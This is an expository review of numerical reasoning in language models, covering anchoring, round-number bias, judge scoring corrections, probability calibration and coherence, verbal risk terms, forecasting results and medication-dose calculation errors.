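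### When a number is evidence

Changing an estimate after seeing a number can be reasonable. Suppose a model estimates from a description that a patient weighs 70 kg, and then reads that a nurse guessed 90 kg. If $x_0$ is the model's own estimate and $a$ is the nurse's, a sensible way to combine them is

$$\text{estimate}=(1-w)\,x_0+w\,a,\qquad w=\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_a^2}$$

where $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_a$ are the typical errors of the two estimates. If both are 15 kg, $w$ is 0.5 and the combined estimate is 80 kg. If the 90 is the patient's room number, it contains no information about weight, so $w$ should be 0 and the estimate should stay at 70 kg.

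The anchor index measures this weight $w$. An index of 0.3 may be appropriate when the number comes from an informed source, but it is an error when the number comes from a slot machine. A question about whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords falls between these cases. People who write such questions often choose a plausible number, and Huang and colleagues chose questions whose answers the models did not know. Part of the effect in the first column of the table may therefore come from models sensibly using the number as a hint.

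The second column, which covers irrelevant numbers, is clearer evidence of a fault. The two columns use different criteria, so the comparison between models is more informative than the exact percentages. The smallest model was affected by irrelevant numbers at least as often as by hints, while the strongest were affected by them much less often. This suggests that stronger models are better at ignoring them. In medicine, a model should take a patient's previous dose into account but not an order number. It is harder to judge a case where the reported risk moves towards a printed cut-off.

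Simple instructions do not eliminate anchoring. When Huang and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to think carefully, the share of questions that showed anchoring, across both kinds, rose slightly from 34.7% to 36.8%. Having the model first set out a standard for its answer reduced the share to 24.7%, but this did not help Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Where anchors act inside a model

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) looked for the parts of a model that carry the anchoring effect. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the correct answer, a low anchor and a high anchor. A sentence before each question described a slot machine that showed one of the anchors. In the control version, a string of Xs with the same number of tokens replaced the anchor.

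The tests covered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with and without instruction tuning. In the tuned Qwen model, low anchors reduced the average answer by 14% of the gap between the low and high anchors, and high anchors raised it by 20%. For a question with anchors of 15 and 49 days, a 20% shift is about 7 days. The effects in the tuned Llama model were only 6% for low anchors and 2% for high anchors.

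Owusu and colleagues then used circuit localization, which searches for a small set of connections between a model's components that accounts for a behavior. They measured the difference $m$ between the model's scores for the correct option and for the anchor option. They ranked connections by how much each seemed to contribute to the change in $m$ caused by the anchor. To test a set of connections $C$, they kept it as it was in the control version and replaced everything else with values from the anchored version. The share of the anchor's effect that $C$ accounts for is

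$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m_{\text{anchored}}}{m_{\text{control}}-m_{\text{anchored}}}$$

With 5% of the connections, this share was 92% for low anchors in the untuned Qwen model, but only 41% in the tuned Llama model. About two-thirds of the top connections were the same for low and high anchors, so a model seems to process both in much the same way. Instruction tuning changed which connections mattered. When Owusu and colleagues used the connections from the tuned Qwen model on the untuned one, the share fell from 92% to 29%.

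The important connections were mostly in the earlier layers of Llama and in the middle and later layers of Qwen. Huang and colleagues also found the effect in early layers, but they examined only Llama 3.1 8B, on ten questions. The early layers may simply be where Llama processes any number in the prompt.

Neither study shows that anchoring depends on how a model represents magnitude. In Owusu and colleagues' experiment, the anchor was also one of the options, so the model may have favored it because the same digits had just appeared. Favoring repeated digits and favoring sizes near the anchor would both reduce $m$. To distinguish them, researchers could leave the anchor out of the options, or change the size information in the anchor's hidden state and see whether the estimate moves. The effect also depends on the format. The tuned Qwen model showed anchoring in both directions on 66% of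 questions with nine options, but on only 2% with two.

### Round numbers

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, asked GPT-4o and three models of the GPT-5.4 family to divide the savings of 1,000 invented clients among 20 investment products. Without web search, 89 to 100% of the percentages they assigned were multiples of 5, though the prompt did not ask for round numbers. When the models had to search the web first, the share fell to 63 to 69% for the GPT-5.4 family and 96% for GPT-4o.

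Ross and Lo measure the preference with a bias index:

$$b=\frac{p_5-0.20}{1-0.20}$$

Here $p_5$ is the share of percentages that are multiples of 5, and 0.20 is the share expected if all whole percentages were equally common. A share of 63% gives $b=0.43/0.80=0.54$, and a share of 100% gives $b=1$.

It is unclear why searching reduced the rounding. Searching also led the models to spread the money more widely, which could require finer percentages. But GPT-4o's portfolios became more diversified than any other model's, and it still used multiples of 5 almost every time.

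People round their estimates too. Both medians in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, 25% and 45%, are multiples of 5. Rounding can accurately convey low precision. An adviser who recommends putting 23% into bonds implies that 23% is meaningfully better than 25%. That would often overstate the adviser's precision since, as Ross and Lo accept, no single allocation is correct for a client. Their index measures how much a model rounds compared with an even spread of percentages, but a sensible human adviser would not produce an even spread either.

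Rounding to the nearest multiple of 5 changes a percentage by at most 2.5 points. This hardly matters for a 60% share in stocks, but it reduces a 2% share to 0%, and it can do the same to the stated probability of a rare side effect.

Round numbers in a prompt can also affect a model's decisions. *CBEval* (Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4o-mini choose between stocks and varied a stated percentage loss from 0 to 100. The probability of choosing one stock should have fallen steadily as the loss grew, but it peaked at multiples of 10.

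Models prefer round numbers in some situations but not others. When Ansari asked instruction-tuned models for a random number from 1 to 100, they almost never chose a multiple of 10, while untuned models chose multiples of 10 about as often as if every number were equally likely. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) reports that people also avoid multiples of 10 when they try to be random. These studies used different models, but they suggest that the preference depends on what the user asks for.

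The evidence for rounding comes only from models' behavior. Many models represent a number's last digit separately, so a model could in principle favor all numbers ending in 0 or 5 at once. Apparently nobody has tested whether this causes the rounding.

### Favorite scores

Developers often have one model grade the outputs of another, and a grading model can overuse certain scores. In CBEval's tests on student essays, models tended to give multiples of 5, most often 65 out of 100. If many essays of different quality get a 65, the grades cannot be used to rank them.

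Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, propose a correction. They first ask the grading model for random numbers on the same scale and record the probability $P_{\text{random}}(y)$ of each score $y$. When the model grades a text, they adjust its probabilities $P(y)$ by

$$\tilde P(y)\propto P(y)\left(\frac{U}{P_{\text{random}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

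and rescale them to add up to 1. $U$ is the probability each score would have if all were equally likely, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 5, the random-number test gives 5 a probability of 40% and 3 a probability of 10%. If the model then considers 5 and 3 equally likely for a text, the correction with $\lambda=1$ makes 3 four times as likely as 5. The final grade is the average of all scores, weighted by their corrected probabilities.

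Asato and colleagues tested this on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In one version, they put the grading instructions before the request for a random number. They also tested an older correction, which measures a model's preferences by having it grade an empty input such as "N/A". The table gives the average rank correlation between the models' scores and human scores:

| Task | No correction | Older correction | Random numbers | Random numbers after grading instructions |
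|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of answers | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Coherence of summaries | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The largest gain is on sentence similarity and comes mostly from Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The other four models rose from 0.75 to 0.78 on average. The method works on output probabilities, so it can reduce a preference without showing where in the model the preference comes from.

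The correction did little for helpfulness, where people most often gave the top score of 4 but most of the models usually gave a 3. The models had shown little preference for 3 in the random-number test, so the correction made a 3 even more likely. Because the random number a model gives most often can differ from the grade it gives most often, developers need some human scores from the same task to check whether the correction helps, as well as to choose $\lambda$.

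## How models state probabilities and risks

A language model asked how likely a drug is to cause a rash may answer "5%". Rounding and anchoring can affect this number like any other estimate, but it is harder to check. If a model says that a patient weighs 70 kg, weighing the patient can show whether it is right. If it gives a 5% risk of a rash, the patient could get a rash or not under that estimate, so checking it takes many such answers, or several answers about the same event.

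### Three numbers called a model's probability

Suppose a developer asks a model whether a patient will get a rash and allows only "yes" or "no". The model computes a probability for the token "yes", perhaps 20%. If the developer asks for a percentage instead, the model may write "5%". Across a thousand patients, perhaps 90% of the model's yes-or-no answers are right. People call all three numbers the model's probability or confidence, but they can differ. When the model writes "5%", it also gives the token "5" a probability, say 60%, which concerns the wording of the answer and not the rash.

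*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) compared token probabilities with written ones on the same 160 questions, each with three possible labels. In 60 of them, the model read passages from a medical study and judged whether the answer to the study's research question was affirmative, negative or inconclusive. For each label, the researchers asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not apply. The two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 100%. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that answered without reasoning, the sum was off by an average of 29 percentage points when they used the probability of the first token, and 12 points when the model wrote its probabilities out.

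The token probabilities leaned towards "no". In 196 of 480 pairs, the model rejected both a statement and its negation, such as "the label is affirmative" and "the label is not affirmative". A program that acts on such answers could do opposite things depending on how a developer words the question. Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Its sums were off by only 6 points, still about five times what random variation between repeated answers would produce.

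When a user wants a model to pick an option at random 30% of the time, the model must give that option's tokens a probability of 30%. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues asked 12 open models with up to 27 billion parameters for random numbers from stated distributions. The models' numbers often differed greatly from those distributions. Fine-tuning typically cut the error to between a quarter and a half of its original size, even for kinds of distribution that the training had not covered, but it made some models worse at arithmetic. This kind of calibration does not make a model better at estimating risks, such as the risk of a rash.

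### Calibration and coherence

For forecasts, calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a model gives each of 50 patients a 20% chance of a side effect, about 10 of them should get it. Researchers often group forecasts by their stated probability and calculate the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar p_b-f_b\right|$$

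Here $n_b$ is the number of forecasts in group $b$, $N$ is the total number of forecasts, $\bar p_b$ is the group's average forecast, and $f_b$ is the share of its events that happened. Suppose a model estimates a 20% risk of a side effect for each of 50 patients, of whom 15 get it, and an 80% risk for each of another 50, of whom 40 get it. The average forecast is off by 10 points in the first group and 0 in the second, so the error is 5 points.

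Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. If 10% of all patients get a side effect, a model that assigns everyone a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't show which patients are at higher risk. Forecasters therefore also use the Brier score, for which lower is better. It is the average of $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

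A set of probabilities is coherent if it follows the rules of probability. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 40% chance that it won't. Someone who accepts both numbers as fair prices would pay 70 cents for a ticket that returns one dollar if it rains, and 40 cents for one that returns a dollar if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $1.10 together and exactly one will pay out, so the buyer loses 10 cents whether or not it rains. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

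A forecaster who is certain of a single outcome is coherent, even if wrong. Forecasts can also be calibrated but incoherent. Suppose it rains on 20% of days in one half of the year and 40% in the other. A model gives these percentages when asked about rain, but always gives 70% when asked about dry weather. Both sets of forecasts are calibrated, the second because 70% of days over the whole year are dry. But the two answers for each day add up to 90% or 110% rather than 100%.

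### Betting against a model

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used this idea to measure incoherence in 15 models. They gave each model a stock's returns over the previous 60 days and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation on either side. Alone or in combination, these ranges form 14 events, such as "a small gain" or "any loss". They asked about each event in a separate session, as if the questions came from different users.

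They then calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading at the model's probabilities:

$$\ell=\max_{\sum_i|b_i|\le 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i)$$

The model gives event $i$ the probability $p_i$, and the bettor stakes $b_i$ on it, where a negative $b_i$ is a bet against the event. $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$, and 0 otherwise. The formula takes the worst outcome for each set of bets, and linear programming finds the bets whose worst outcome is best. In the rain example, $\ell$ is 0.05 rather than 0.10 because the two one-dollar tickets count as two dollars of stakes. $\ell$ also measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent, since changing each by 5 points, to 65% and 35%, would make them coherent.

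In one case, a model assigned a probability of 40.00% to a small loss, 38.33% to a small gain, and 81.67% to either. The first two add up to 78.33%, so a bettor could use the mismatch to guarantee a profit of about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

The open model GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent, with an average profit of 0.2 cents per dollar. The profit was at least 1 cent in 6 of the 100 cases, and rounding could explain at most 0.005 cents. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average profit of 20 cents. The 15 models included Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but not the newest models of late 2026. Each model ran at its provider's default reasoning setting, so the ranking may partly reflect how much each one reasoned before answering.

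Andrews and Sarkar found that adding an irrelevant note from the person making the request made GPT-OSS-120B up to about ten times less coherent. They tested seven notes, one at a time. The two that reduced coherence most were "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and a note from someone who knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Even mentioning a phone battery at 70% or a cup of coffee that morning had a significant effect.

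Anchoring could explain some of this. Suppose a model gives 30% to an event and 70% to its opposite, and the note pulls every forecast a tenth of the way towards 70%. The first forecast rises to 34% and the second stays at 70%, so they add up to 104%. This would allow a profit of 2 cents per dollar, ten times GPT-OSS-120B's usual average. But anchoring on a number cannot explain the effect of coffee or optimism.

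When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared, so the model can make coherent forecasts when the related questions appear together. Adding a table of how often past returns had fallen in each range also made the forecasts more coherent, but adding a news headline or an instruction to count the past returns made them less coherent. The experiments with different prompts used only this model, and all the questions were about stocks.

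### From numbers to words and back

Models often describe risks in words. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic asked 19 models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, to turn 11 probability expressions into numbers from 0 to 100. They compared the answers with averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 studies of people.

On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The models gave most of the other expressions somewhat higher numbers than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. This word is unusual because some people take it to mean almost no chance and others about 50%.

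Petridis and colleagues warn that a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" may infer a lower risk than the model associates with that word. This is plausible, but they tested words in isolation. A model may use them differently when describing a real side effect, and people's interpretations also depend on context.

A second experiment tested whether each model was consistent with itself. The researchers gave it a number, such as 15, and asked for a word or short phrase to describe that probability. In a new query, they gave it its own phrase and asked for a number. If the model described 15 as "unlikely" and then gave 20 for "unlikely", the error was 5 points. They did this 150 times per model. A model that answered 50 every time would have an average error of about 25 points.

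| Model | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

Some error is unavoidable because a model uses fewer phrases than there are numbers. If it converts its phrases back into $k$ different numbers, the smallest possible average error is about $25/k$. GPT-5.5 used 15 different numbers, which makes its minimum 1.7 points. That is less than half of its actual error, and the rest came from inconsistency.

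A model can score well on this test and still make huge relative errors on small risks. If it describes a 0.01% risk as "very unlikely" and then converts that phrase to 5%, the error is just under 5 percentage points, close to GPT-5.5's average, but the new figure is 500 times the original.

### Why forecasts can be good anyway

AI systems now forecast real events about as well as professionals. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots in a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Such bots typically collect news and ask one or more language models for a forecast. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points.

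The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from July 2026, in which several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. This comparison is less direct because the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them.

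Incoherence worsens Brier scores only slightly. Suppose the true chance of rain is 65%, and a model says 70% for rain and 40% for no rain. A tournament normally asks only one of the two questions, so the contradiction doesn't affect the score. Either answer is off by 5 points, which raises the expected Brier score by $0.05^2=0.0025$, from 0.2275 to 0.23. In Andrews and Sarkar's study, the least coherent model was about 100 times as incoherent as the most coherent one, but the Brier scores of all 15 models lay between 0.197 and 0.216, though more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

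The tournament result also depends on pooling. Four of the ten professionals scored higher than every individual bot, so the bots did better as a team than alone. Pooling works because errors in opposite directions cancel. If each of $n$ forecasts has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average forecast has a variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

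Averaging ten forecasts cuts the typical error to 32% of a single forecast's if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 74% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

Asking the same model again therefore helps less than asking a different one. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of Andrews and Sarkar's questions, so averaging its answers made them only slightly more coherent. Assigning a model different roles also has a limited effect. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had models play panels of security experts. Estimates from different experts played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while estimates from the same expert played by different models differed by 4.8 points. After the experts saw a summary of one another's views, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points.

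Adding weak forecasters to a team can make its forecasts worse. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus found that the best bot alone trailed by 4.5 points and teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2. Much larger teams did clearly worse.

Pooling does not guarantee coherence either. Metaculus takes the median of a team's forecasts for yes-or-no questions. Suppose three forecasters give three candidates in an election the following chances:

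| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Second forecaster | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Third forecaster | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Median | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Each forecaster's probabilities add up to 100%, but the medians add up to only 90%. For multiple-choice questions, Metaculus rescales the medians to add up to 100%. It cannot do this when related events appear as separate questions.

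### One in 10,000 or one in 100,000

If ten million people take a drug, a fatal side effect with a risk of 1 in 10,000 kills about 1,000 of them, and one with a risk of 1 in 100,000 kills about 100. Apparently no published study has tested whether language models reliably treat these two risks differently.

The usual tests of forecasts are nearly useless for very small risks. If the true risk is 1 in 10,000 and a model's estimate is 1 in 100,000, the error worsens its expected Brier score by less than one hundred-millionth. Researchers checking its calibration would need tens of thousands of forecasts to observe even a few events. It would be easier to ask models for risks that large medical studies have already measured, and score the ratio between the answer and the measured risk.

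The output format can also hide the difference. Andrews and Sarkar asked for probabilities with four decimal places, so 1 in 10,000 becomes 0.0001 but 1 in 100,000 rounds to zero. Jev gives only two decimal places, and Li and colleagues cite an analysis in which it never answered 0 in 2.4 million cases. Its smallest answer was therefore 1%, which is a hundred times too high for a risk of 1 in 10,000.

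Token probabilities are not a good substitute for stated probabilities. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested whether models give improbable events a higher probability than impossible ones. Pythia 1B, an older and very small model, did so in only 33.5% of pairs when the impossible event was related to the context and the improbable one was not. Guessing would give 50%. A token's probability depends partly on which words usually occur together, so it can be high for something that cannot happen.

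A logarithmic layout of numbers should help a model tell 10,000 from 100,000. But to compare a risk of 1 in 10,000 with a risk of 1 in 100,000, the model must also recognize that a larger denominator means a smaller risk. Tokenization may make this harder. Llama 3's tokenizer splits 10000 into 100|00 and 100000 into 100|000, so the two risks differ only in the last token.

It is unknown whether such details cause errors in stated risks. Apparently no study links incoherent or poorly calibrated probabilities to how numbers are arranged inside a model. Andrews and Sarkar's results suggest a different cause for much of the incoherence, since GPT-OSS-120B could produce coherent probabilities when given all the questions together.

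### The same risk in different formats

A risk of 1 in 10,000 can also be written as 0.01%, 10 in 100,000, or 100 in a million, but people do not treat these formats as equal. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a 5% chance generally seems less risky to people than a 1 in 20 chance. They may also think 1 in 700 is a larger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number.

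*Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) describes a related error called ratio bias, in which 10 in 100 seems more than 1 in 10 because 10 is more than 1. It is also called denominator neglect, because people pay too little attention to the second number. Some people also lack the basic skills to compare risks. In surveys in Germany and the United States, 20% of people could not say which of 1%, 5% and 10% was the largest risk, and almost 30% could not do so for 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000.

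Strong models can compare ordinary numbers almost perfectly, so they would probably answer these survey questions correctly. It is less clear whether they would recommend the same treatment when a risk is stated in a different format. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) gave six models a standard test of denominator neglect, a choice between a small and a large tray. But the models were imitating human survey respondents, so a biased choice could be a successful imitation rather than the model's own error.

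The format can also affect how models combine probabilities. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people has a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Only about 1.8% of people who test positive have the disease, but many people think that someone with a positive result almost certainly has it, because they neglect the base rate, which is how common the disease is. Counts make the answer easier to see. Of 10,000 people, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive, as do about 500 of the 9,990 healthy people, so only 9 of about 509 people with a positive result have the disease. *CogBias* (2026) cites studies in which such counts reduced base-rate neglect in people and in language models. The study of language models dates from 2022, so the effect may differ in current ones.

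Researchers could test all of this with the method Andrews and Sarkar used. If a model gives different prices for the same event when its probability is written as 0.01% and as 1 in 10,000, the model is incoherent, and researchers can detect this without knowing the true risk.

### Models as risk assessors

Some researchers already use models to supply probabilities for safety assessments. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated how much AI increases the damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. Each estimate multiplies four factors:

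$$\text{annual damage}=\text{attackers}\times\text{attempts per attacker}\times P(\text{success})\times\text{damage per success}$$

An attack has several steps that must all succeed, so its chance of success is itself a product of the chances for each step. Such an assessment needs thousands of numbers, too many for human experts to supply, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security experts.

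Nine human experts also gave estimates for one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company. The model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average and never off by more than 15%. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the model's answers were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if a model's estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage are each half the experts', its total is an eighth of theirs. The experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's.

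Some of the model's answers also contradicted each other. The prompt described the hardest task a hypothetical AI could do and explained that the AI could do all the easier tasks too. The model's risk estimate should therefore never fall as the hardest task gets harder, but in some cases it did. The model also tended to give narrow, symmetrical ranges, even where the original estimate allowed for rare but very large losses. Leaving out such losses lowers the average, which helped make it look as if current AI reduced the expected damage from espionage. One human expert checked all the model's values for implausible ones, but Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact results for decisions.

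Lorenz and Fritz validated such estimates more thoroughly. In one test, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 predicted how often an AI agent would succeed on a hacking benchmark, given the scores of other agents. Their average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for predicting the other agents' average. Their expected calibration errors were 1.6 to 4.1 points. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the predictions were no longer useful on two of the three benchmarks. This suggests that the models used knowledge of the agents and not just patterns in the scores.

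The models' statements about their own uncertainty were less reliable. Across the five models in the study, the simulated experts' ranges of plausible values contained the true value in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the ransomware assessment and found that one large disagreement with the human experts came from an ambiguous question. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and the average payment is 550,000 dollars. The question was about the amount paid by those who pay, but most of the simulated experts started from the average over all victims, which they correctly calculated as 165,000 dollars. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median.

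Agreement with experts is weaker evidence than agreement with outcomes, because the experts may be wrong. The benchmark test uses outcomes, but the success rates are often well above 1% and the prompt includes results for similar agents, so the test does not show that a model can estimate the chance of a rare disaster. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that forecasting benchmarks do not yet cover the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

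For some risks, no such test is possible. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models answered a question about existential risk from AI that 1,321 AI researchers had answered earlier. The models' answers averaged 10.2%, and the middle 90% ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The researchers' answers averaged 16.2%, with a median of 5%, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

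The models' agreement does not make their estimate more trustworthy. They learned from much of the same text, in which 10% may be a common answer, so their errors are probably correlated. By the formula for pooled forecasts, 241 models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as two independent forecasters.

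## Doses and other medical calculations

Doses are easier to check than risks, because anyone who has the rule and the patient's details can work out the right answer. Suppose a parent asks whether a child with a fever can have more painkiller. To answer, a model has to:

1. recall the rule, such as 10 mg per kilogram, at least six hours apart
2. find the child's weight and the earlier doses in the parent's message
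3. convert units, for example from pounds to kilograms
4. calculate the new dose and the total for the day
5. compare the results with every limit that applies, including the single dose, the interval and the daily total
6. notice if something is missing, such as the time of the last dose.

A mistake at any step can make the answer wrong, but only some of the steps depend much on how a model represents numbers.

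### Tenfold errors

Levin, Orkaby and colleagues (2025), in *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, used a typical calculation. A doctor orders 10 mg per kilogram of the painkiller dipyrone for a child who weighs 10 kg. The 50 ml bottle contains 1.25 g per 5 ml. The nurse must work out how many milliliters to give.

$$10\times 10=100\ \text{mg}\qquad \frac{1250\ \text{mg}}{5\ \text{ml}}=250\ \text{mg/ml}\qquad \frac{100}{250}=0.4\ \text{ml}$$

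The size of the bottle is irrelevant. Someone who misplaces the decimal point and converts 1.25 g to 125 mg gets a concentration of 25 mg/ml and a volume of 4 ml. The child then receives 1,000 mg instead of 100 mg, although every other step was correct. Writing the volume as ".4 ml" can have the same result if the nurse misses the decimal point.

A model with only a rough sense of magnitude can distinguish 4 from 40, but to notice a tenfold dosing error, it also needs to know what a normal dose is, because both 0.4 ml and 4 ml are ordinary amounts to draw into a syringe.

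*Tenfold medication errors* (Doherty and Donnell, 2012) examined five years of incident reports from a children's hospital. Of 6,643 reports about medication, 252 described a tenfold error, and 22 of those described harm to the patient. Staff reported about one tenfold error per 1,600 patient days, but the true rate is probably higher because reporting was voluntary. Morphine was the drug involved most often, and common causes included miscalculated doses, badly documented decimal points and confusion over zeros.

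Prescribing errors of all kinds are much more common. *Mapping the prevalence and nature of drug related problems among hospitalised children* found a median prevalence of 6.5% across 16 British studies. According to *Global Prevalence and Associated Factors of Medication Errors in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients*, children may be up to three times as likely as adults to experience a medication error. One reason is that few medicines come in children's doses, so staff often have to calculate and prepare a dose from an adult product.

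### Calculating with all the numbers supplied

In the summer of 2024, Levin and colleagues gave nine medical calculation questions to 101 nurses and three models. The nurses got 93.1% right on average. GPT-4o and a Claude 3 model got all nine right, and Llama 3 8B got six.

Nine questions are too few to measure a rare error. A model that was wrong 28% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. The speed comparison is even less informative. The nurses took 27 minutes on average, but the standard deviation was more than two hours, which suggests that some left the survey open while doing something else.

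*MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, October 2026) was a much larger test that used radiation doses instead of drug doses. It gave 12 models 300 or 600 calculations each, such as working out the output of a treatment beam from raw instrument readings. The questions supplied the measurements and other data, but the harder ones assumed some knowledge of the standard procedures. The models could not use a calculator or run code. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 99.3% and 100%.

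Nusrat read all nine answers from these four models that the grading program had marked wrong. Four of them followed an official report on radiation shielding where the benchmark's own questions departed from it or left something open. The other five contained real errors, and three of those were tenfold:

| Model | Correct dose, in gray | Model's dose, in gray |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.7499 | 0.07499 |
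| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.6828 | 6.828 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.332 | 13.32 |

The four models gave 2,100 answers, so about one in 700 had a misplaced decimal point. This rate is not directly comparable with the hospital figure, which counts errors per patient day and includes only those that someone noticed and reported. But the strongest models of late 2026 still occasionally make this mistake when they work without tools.

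Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 93.7%, and many of its errors had a different cause. In one type of question, the machine's stated output applied to a point slightly farther from the radiation source than the center of the treatment. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so the calculation needs a correction factor:

$$\left(\frac{100+d}{100}\right)^2$$

Here $d$ is the extra distance in centimeters. If $d$ is 1.5, the factor is 1.03. Sonnet left this factor out in 19 of 20 answers, which would have given patients 3.0 to 6.5% too much radiation, depending on the beam. In some answers, it stated that no correction was needed. With its reasoning set to high, Sonnet still left it out in 14 of 20 answers. Extra reasoning greatly improved GPT-5's multiplication in Kreitner and colleagues' tests, but it helps less when a model starts from the wrong rule.

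The models were also better at noticing unit errors than omitted factors. Nusrat planted errors in worked calculations and asked the models to find them. GPT-6 Luna and the open model gpt-oss-120b both found all 14 unit errors, but they found only 33 and 35 of the 44 omitted factors, respectively. Unit errors tend to make a result many times too large or too small, so a rough sense of size could help a model spot them. But the models might instead have recognized the missing conversion without considering the size of the result.

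### Choosing the formula and finding the values

Doctors' questions rarely come with a list of inputs, so MedCalc-Bench, a 2024 test based on patient notes, is closer to real use. It has about 1,000 notes and covers 55 common clinical calculators, such as a measure of kidney function or a risk score. The model has to know the formula and find the right values in the note. An answer that comes from an equation counts as correct if it is within 5% of the true value.

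This tolerance hides some mistakes, as Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) show in *From Scores to Steps*. In one case, a patient had a sodium level of 127 and a glucose level of 527, and the question asked for the sodium level corrected for the high glucose. The correct calculation and the model's were:

$$127+0.024\times(527-100)=137.2$$

$$127+0.016\times 527=135.4$$

The model did the arithmetic correctly, but its formula had the wrong coefficient and left out a subtraction. The answer still counted as correct on the benchmark because it was within 5% of the correct value. Wang and colleagues removed 108 faulty questions, then required the formula, values, arithmetic and final answer all to be right, with a tighter tolerance for rounding. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

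They also tested two kinds of help. One looked up the formula and added it to the prompt, and the other had the model write a short program to do the calculation. The table shows how many errors of each type Llama 3.1 8B made on the 940 remaining questions. One answer can contain several errors.

| Type of error | No help | Formula | Program | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or distorted formula | 757 | 211 | 776 | 170 |
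| Value missing | 308 | 142 | 430 | 131 |
| Wrong value taken from the note | 301 | 213 | 416 | 237 |
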